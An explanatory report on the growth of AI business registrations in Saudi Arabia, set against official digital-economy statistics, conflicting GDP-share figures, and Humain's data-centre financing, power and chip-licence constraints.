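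Registrations can also show interest in AI business before there is any revenue to measure. A founder who expects to sell AI services in the spring may register the previous autumn. American data support using early paperwork as a signal. Applications for tax numbers surged in mid-2020, when many economists expected few new businesses. Most applicants never hired anyone, but *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic* (Decker and Haltiwanger, 2023) found that a rise in new employers and in the jobs they created followed the surge.

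The growth rate can also be more informative than the total. If one in ten AI registrations belonged to a business doing AI work in September 2025, and the share was the same in September 2026, the number of such businesses would have risen from about 1,885 to about 2,470. That is the same 31% growth as in registrations, even though the ministry's total would be ten times too high as a count of AI firms.

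The number of businesses doing AI work rose by 31% only if their share of registrations stayed the same, and it may not have. If the share had fallen from 10% to 8% because more existing companies added AI to their entries just in case, the number would have grown by only about 5%. If the share had risen to 12% because better models made it easier to find paying customers, the number would have grown by about 57%.

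## How does the rise relate to the digital economy and to AI investment?

Saudi Arabia's official statistics do not yet show what the rise in AI registrations has added to the economy. They have no separate figure for AI, and the latest survey of the digital economy covers 2024, before the 31% rise. Large-scale AI investment has grown over the same period, led by the state-backed company Humain. But its projects add few entries to the register, and there is little evidence so far that they have prompted small businesses to register for AI.

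### What counts as the digital economy

The digital economy made up 16.0% of Saudi GDP in 2024, according to *Digital economy’s share of Saudi Arabia’s GDP reaches 16.0% in 2024* by GASTAT, the Saudi statistics authority. The broad definition in GASTAT's *Methodology and Quality Report for the Digital Economy Statistics 2024* (2025) includes all activity that relies on digital inputs, such as software, networks and data, or is significantly improved by them. GASTAT estimates the value added by this activity and divides it by GDP.

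Argaam's *Digital economy accounts for 15.6% of Saudi GDP in 2023* (2025) describes three levels within the total. Businesses at the core level produce information and communications technology (ICT). Those at the narrow level rely on digital inputs, and those at the broad level use such inputs to improve what they sell. The annual report of the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) gives software as an example for the core level, sharing platforms for the narrow level, and farming and health technology for the broad level.

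| Level | Share of GDP, 2023 | Share of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Narrow | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Broad | 10.7% | 10.9% |
| **Digital economy** | **15.6%** | **16.0%** |

The broad level accounts for about two-thirds of the digital economy, so technology companies produce far less than 16% of Saudi output. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could add to the broad level without registering for AI. The total also depends on how much improvement GASTAT treats as significant.

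The digital economy's share of GDP has not followed AI registrations closely. It was 14.0% in 2022, according to GASTAT's *إحصاءات الاقتصاد الرقمي لعام 2022م* (Digital Economy Statistics for 2022), the first survey of its kind. It rose by 1.6 percentage points in 2023 but only 0.4 in 2024, while AI registrations grew by more than 40% in both years. Part of the 2023 rise may have come from that year's fall in Saudi oil output and prices, which reduced GDP and raised the share of everything else.

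### Where AI appears in the statistics

GASTAT bases its estimate mainly on a yearly survey of 35,195 establishments, its term for business units with a commercial registration, including companies. The sample includes every establishment with at least 50 employees and a selection of smaller ones. GASTAT classifies each establishment by the activity that earns it the most revenue.

For some of its data, GASTAT uses the Ministry of Commerce's counts of registrations for e-commerce, software publishing and cloud computing, but not for AI.

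ICT businesses had operating revenue of 249.8 billion riyals (about $67 billion) in 2024. Telecommunications earned more than half of it, 133.9 billion, and computer programming, the class that includes AI technologies, earned 31.1 billion.

Even the programming figure is far too broad to use for AI. Dividing all 31.1 billion riyals among the 14,585 AI registrations in force at the end of 2024 gives about 2.1 million riyals ($570,000) per registration, but ordinary software firms must have earned much of that money. The figure also excludes any AI revenue earned by telephone companies, banks or builders.

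Spending on technology has grown more slowly than AI registrations. MCIT puts the ICT market at 199 billion riyals in 2025, up 10.5%. Its figures imply growth of about 14% for information technology alone, compared with 35% for AI registrations that year. (A market figure normally measures what customers spend, which may be why it is lower than the operating revenue of ICT firms.)

In its November survey of the register, Al-Eqtisadiah cited the 16% share and the 249.8 billion riyals alongside the growth in AI registrations, and argued that registrations were growing within a sector with real economic activity. The sector does have real activity, but both figures are from 2024 and the registrations in question are from 2026, so a business that registered in March 2026 could not have contributed to either figure.

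The next digital-economy survey will cover 2025, which includes only the first three months of the period behind the 31% rise, and most of that period falls in 2026. GASTAT aims to publish within 180 days of the end of a year, but it issued the methodology for the 2024 survey on 30 December 2025. If the 2026 survey takes as long, its results will appear around the end of 2027.

In 2025, operating revenue for Saudi business as a whole rose by 2.3% to 5,628 billion riyals, and investment in fixed assets rose by 0.4% to 992 billion, according to GASTAT. Both grew much more slowly than the commercial register. But these totals include very large businesses, so even rapid growth among small AI firms would barely change them.

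### Two values for the same digital economy

The Saudi government has published two values for the digital economy in 2025, 522 billion riyals and 745.9 billion riyals, and has described each as about 16% of GDP.

Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia became a global AI economy player* (2026) gives the lower value, 522 billion riyals, for "last year", up 75% from 297 billion in 2017. The newspaper took it from Al-Eqtisadiah's analysts, who cited a report by Ocean X. The communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, gave the same value at a press conference at the end of August, according to Ajel News' *Saudi digital economy grows to SAR 522 billion, telecoms minister says* (2026). Zawya (2026) quotes the minister's figure as nearly $140 billion, the same amount in dollars. The outlets are probably repeating a single estimate.

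Growth from 297 billion to 522 billion riyals over eight years averages 7.3% a year:

(522 / 297)^(1/8) − 1 = 0.073

But 522 billion riyals is only 11% of Saudi Arabia's 2024 GDP, which was about 4.7 trillion riyals. For it to be 16%, GDP would have to be about 3.3 trillion riyals (522 / 0.16 = 3,263 billion), which is much too low. In 2025, GASTAT revised its estimate of 2023 GDP upwards by 14%, to about 4.5 trillion riyals.

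MCIT's annual report gives the higher value, 745.9 billion riyals, which implies GDP of about 4.7 trillion. GASTAT's figures for ICT businesses allow a rough check. These businesses had revenue of 249.8 billion riyals and operating expenditure of 122.2 billion, a difference of 127.6 billion. If that difference is close to the value added at the core level, which was 2.7% of GDP, then GDP was again about 4.7 trillion riyals. This assumes that operating expenditure excludes wages, which GASTAT lists separately.

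Neither the choice of year nor the 2025 revision can explain the lower value, because even the old estimate of GDP for 2023 was about 3.9 trillion riyals, well above 3.3 trillion. A misprint is also unlikely, because MCIT's *Saudi Arabia's Digital Economy* (2025) had earlier put the digital economy at 495 billion riyals and 15% of GDP, which also implies a GDP of 3.3 trillion.

The most likely explanation is the price basis. To compare 2025 with 2017, analysts often value both years' output at the prices of one earlier year, which removes inflation and would give a lower total for 2025. The 522 billion may instead follow a narrower definition, and GASTAT's 16% may have been attached to it by mistake, but then it would be a coincidence that the earlier pair of figures implied almost the same GDP.

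MCIT's report lists the higher value, 745.9 billion riyals, as both the target for 2025 and the result, so officials may have derived one from the other. MCIT's *Vision 2030 Achievements* also gives the 16% share for 2025, but GASTAT has not yet published a survey for that year, so the ministry may have carried the 2024 share forward.

Comparing values from the two series would be misleading. Most of the 51% difference between the 495 billion riyals in the April 2025 article and the 745.9 billion in the annual report comes from the change of series. GASTAT's percentages are safer for following the trend because they come from one survey with one definition.

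### Humain and its money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. The company builds data centres, rents out computing power, develops AI models such as the Arabic-language ALLaM, and sells AI applications to businesses.

Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, a deal first announced in October 2025. PIF keeps the other 51%. Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026) reports that Aramco is putting about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash into the company during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. The cash alone is about 11 times what all Saudi AI start-ups raised from investors in 2025.

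Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by 2030, and EnterpriseAM reports a longer-term target of 6 GW. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can use, and 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts (MW).

Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those that do no AI work, had a total capacity of about 470 MW in 2026, up from about 70 MW in 2021, according to MCIT's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). The catalogue is a brochure for investors and elsewhere gives more than 500 MW. Even if Humain already owned all 470 MW, it would need to add about 600 MW a year to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, while the whole country added about 400 MW in the five years to 2026.

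### What is financed, under construction and running

Most of the planned capacity has only been announced so far. The table shows the stage each project had reached by November 2026. Some rows overlap, so adding their capacities together would count some capacity twice.

| Project | Capacity | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's overall plan | 3 GW by 2030 | Announced, with Aramco's cash going to the company as a whole |
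| xAI data centre with Humain | 500 MW | Announced |
| Financing framework with the National Infrastructure Fund | up to 250 MW | Non-binding, with loans signed for just over half the money |
| Loan for AI chips | about 25 MW | Financed |
| Loan for grid connections | up to 1 GW | Financed |
| Expansion with Nvidia | up to 84 MW | Announced, with the first chips planned for late 2026 |
| Nebius at Neom | up to 50 MW | Preliminary agreement, on a campus under construction |
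| All data centres in the country | about 470 MW | Running |

In January 2026, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, agreed a non-binding framework with Humain worth up to $1.2 billion, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026). In November, the two signed the first loans, worth 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), under Infra's financing programme for AI data centres. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the money will pay for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, and for substations and grid connections.

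The blog article *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) breaks down the sum. Up to 1.1 billion riyals is for GPUs with about 25 MW of capacity, and up to 1.4 billion is for grid connections that could serve 1 GW. The GPU loan therefore covers less than 1% of Humain's 3 GW plan. At the same cost per megawatt, GPUs for the whole plan would cost about $35 billion, more than 13 times Aramco's cash contribution.

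In October 2026, Humain announced plans to expand its AI capacity with Nvidia, the American chipmaker, by up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs. Humain plans to install the first of these GPUs in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The announcement did not include a contract value.

The same week, the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for a planned campus at Neom, the new development on the Red Sea coast (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026) describes the deal as a preliminary framework with Humain and the developer DataVolt, on a site already under construction.

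Foreign technology companies are also involved in other projects. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a 500 MW project with Humain in November 2025, and MCIT's catalogue quotes Musk as calling that size "just the beginning". *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud project in the country was due to launch in 2026.

### Power and chips

MCIT's catalogue lists 12.8 GW of available power capacity across Saudi Arabia's grid, more than four times the 3 GW that Humain would use. The ministry also offers investors electricity prices fixed for 15 years. But a data centre can't use the spare capacity until a line and a substation connect it to the grid.

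According to the catalogue, a full grid connection takes up to 30 months. If work began when Humain and Infra signed the grid loan in November 2026, the connections could be ready by about May 2029. That would leave about 20 months to install and start up most of the computers in the 2030 plan. Nexithon Technologies may therefore be right that grid connections will delay Saudi projects more than chips will.

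American companies need a licence from the US government to export the most advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The expansion announced in October 2026 would use most of that allowance, and might exceed it if each of the newer chips planned for 2027 counts as more than one GB300.

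The 3 GW plan would need licences for far more chips. The October expansion has about 320 GPUs per megawatt. At that density, 3 GW would hold about 960,000 GPUs, more than 27 times the 2025 allowance. Newer chips use more power, which would lower the number, but Humain would still need permission for several hundred thousand.

Al-Eqtisadiah also warns that disrupted supply chains and higher shipping and energy costs could affect Saudi businesses' plans to expand. Data centres are exposed to these risks because they import most of their equipment.

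### One large project and thousands of small firms

A data centre can add a great deal to output while adding almost nothing to the number of registrations. Suppose that Humain rents out the 27,000 GPUs in its October plan for $2 an hour each and that customers use them 80% of the time. The yearly revenue would be:

27,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × $2 = about $378 million, or 1.4 billion riyals

The price and the rate of use are assumptions. The 5,847 AI registrations added in the year to September 2026 would have to bring in an average of about 243,000 riyals ($65,000) each to produce the same amount. A busy consultant could earn that much, but an owner who listed AI just in case would earn nothing from it.

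Humain could double its capacity without changing the ministry's AI count, although new subsidiaries might add a few entries.

On the same assumptions, 3 GW of data centres would earn about 51 billion riyals a year, equal to about 1% of GDP. That would be a large addition to the ICT sector, which MCIT estimates contributes 126 billion riyals to GDP. However, the data centres would add less to GDP than they earn, because they have to buy electricity and other services.

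Construction spending adds less to GDP than the size of the loans suggests. When Humain buys a billion riyals' worth of American chips, statisticians record the billion as investment and subtract it as imports, so the purchase adds roughly nothing to GDP. Saudi builders and electricians add to output while they work on the site, and the chips add to it later, when customers pay to use them. GASTAT reports that imports of ICT goods had already risen from 54.9 billion riyals in 2023 to 67.9 billion in 2024.

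GASTAT's survey includes every large employer, so it should record Humain's revenue directly once the company has 50 staff. But it estimates the revenue of very small firms from a sample, and if a few hundred new AI consultancies open, their combined revenue could easily be smaller than the margin of error.

### Do the large projects help small firms?

Humain cannot have started the rise in registrations, because about 17,000 AI registrations were already in force by the end of June 2025, roughly a month after the company launched. That is more than two-thirds of the September 2026 total. Large projects may still have encouraged some owners to register, through cheaper computing, contracts or public support.

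Cheaper computing is possibly the most direct link between AI investment and the rise in registrations. EconoTimes reports that Humain wants its Nvidia expansion to widen access for businesses and developers. But 50 of the expansion's 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The remaining 34 MW would power about 11,000 GPUs. Nebius could also rent out its capacity at Neom to small firms, in Saudi Arabia or abroad.

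Small firms did not have to wait for this capacity. In GASTAT's first digital-economy survey, 48% of establishments already bought cloud computing services. A programmer in Jeddah can also use a foreign AI model over the internet. If a small chatbot business spends 2,000 riyals a month on computing, a 50% price cut would save it 12,000 riyals a year, much less than an employee costs. A firm that trains its own models would save far more, but few Saudi firms do so.

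The location of computing could matter more than its price for some work. A government office or bank may want its data to stay in Saudi Arabia, and a small firm can meet that condition more easily if it can rent computing there. MCIT would have to ask new AI firms where they run their systems to find out how often this happens.

Contracts could spread some of the AI investment to smaller firms. Aramco plans to use Humain's systems across its industrial operations, and small Saudi firms might adapt software for individual plants. But Humain could also do that work itself, and some small firms would lose business if Aramco moved projects from independent suppliers to Humain, which it partly owns.

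A product launched in August 2026 could either increase or reduce the work available to small AI firms. "AI in a Box", from Humain and the American chipmaker AMD, is a ready-made computing system for companies that are beginning to use AI, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). It is meant for industries such as oil and gas, finance and manufacturing. Buyers might hire local consultants to connect it to their own data. But if it is as easy to use as Humain intends, it could replace some of the installation work that small AI firms sell.

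Public support for small firms is better documented, though it comes mostly from MCIT's programmes rather than the data-centre projects. The ministry says it helped more than 200 public and private organisations adopt AI and other new technologies in 2025. Each could become a customer for a Saudi supplier.

MCIT's National Technology Development Program gave technology companies at least 222 million riyals in grants. It lists 3,370 supported companies and appears to list 473 companies established in AI. Those 473 would equal only 2.4% of the AI registrations in force at the end of 2025, too few to explain much of the rise.

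MCIT credits the companies the programme supported with 22.25 billion riyals of GDP and 20,600 new jobs, or more than a million riyals for each new job. The average for the whole ICT sector is about 307,000 riyals per worker. The GDP figure probably includes output from existing staff, or from several years, so it is a poor guide to what a newly supported firm produces.

Much of the support tied directly to data centres is for their builders and operators. MCIT's catalogue lists land, long-term loans and duty-free GPU imports for qualifying projects. It also lists subsidies of up to 90% of training costs for small and medium-sized firms, but the courses are meant to prepare staff for data centres. An electrical contractor could benefit from these subsidies without registering as an AI business.

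In September 2026, MCIT and Humain agreed to work together on infrastructure, investment opportunities and specialised studies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026). The agreement is also meant to prepare the country to use AI more widely. It could help small firms if it leads to a quota of low-cost computing for start-ups or a requirement that Humain buy some services from them.
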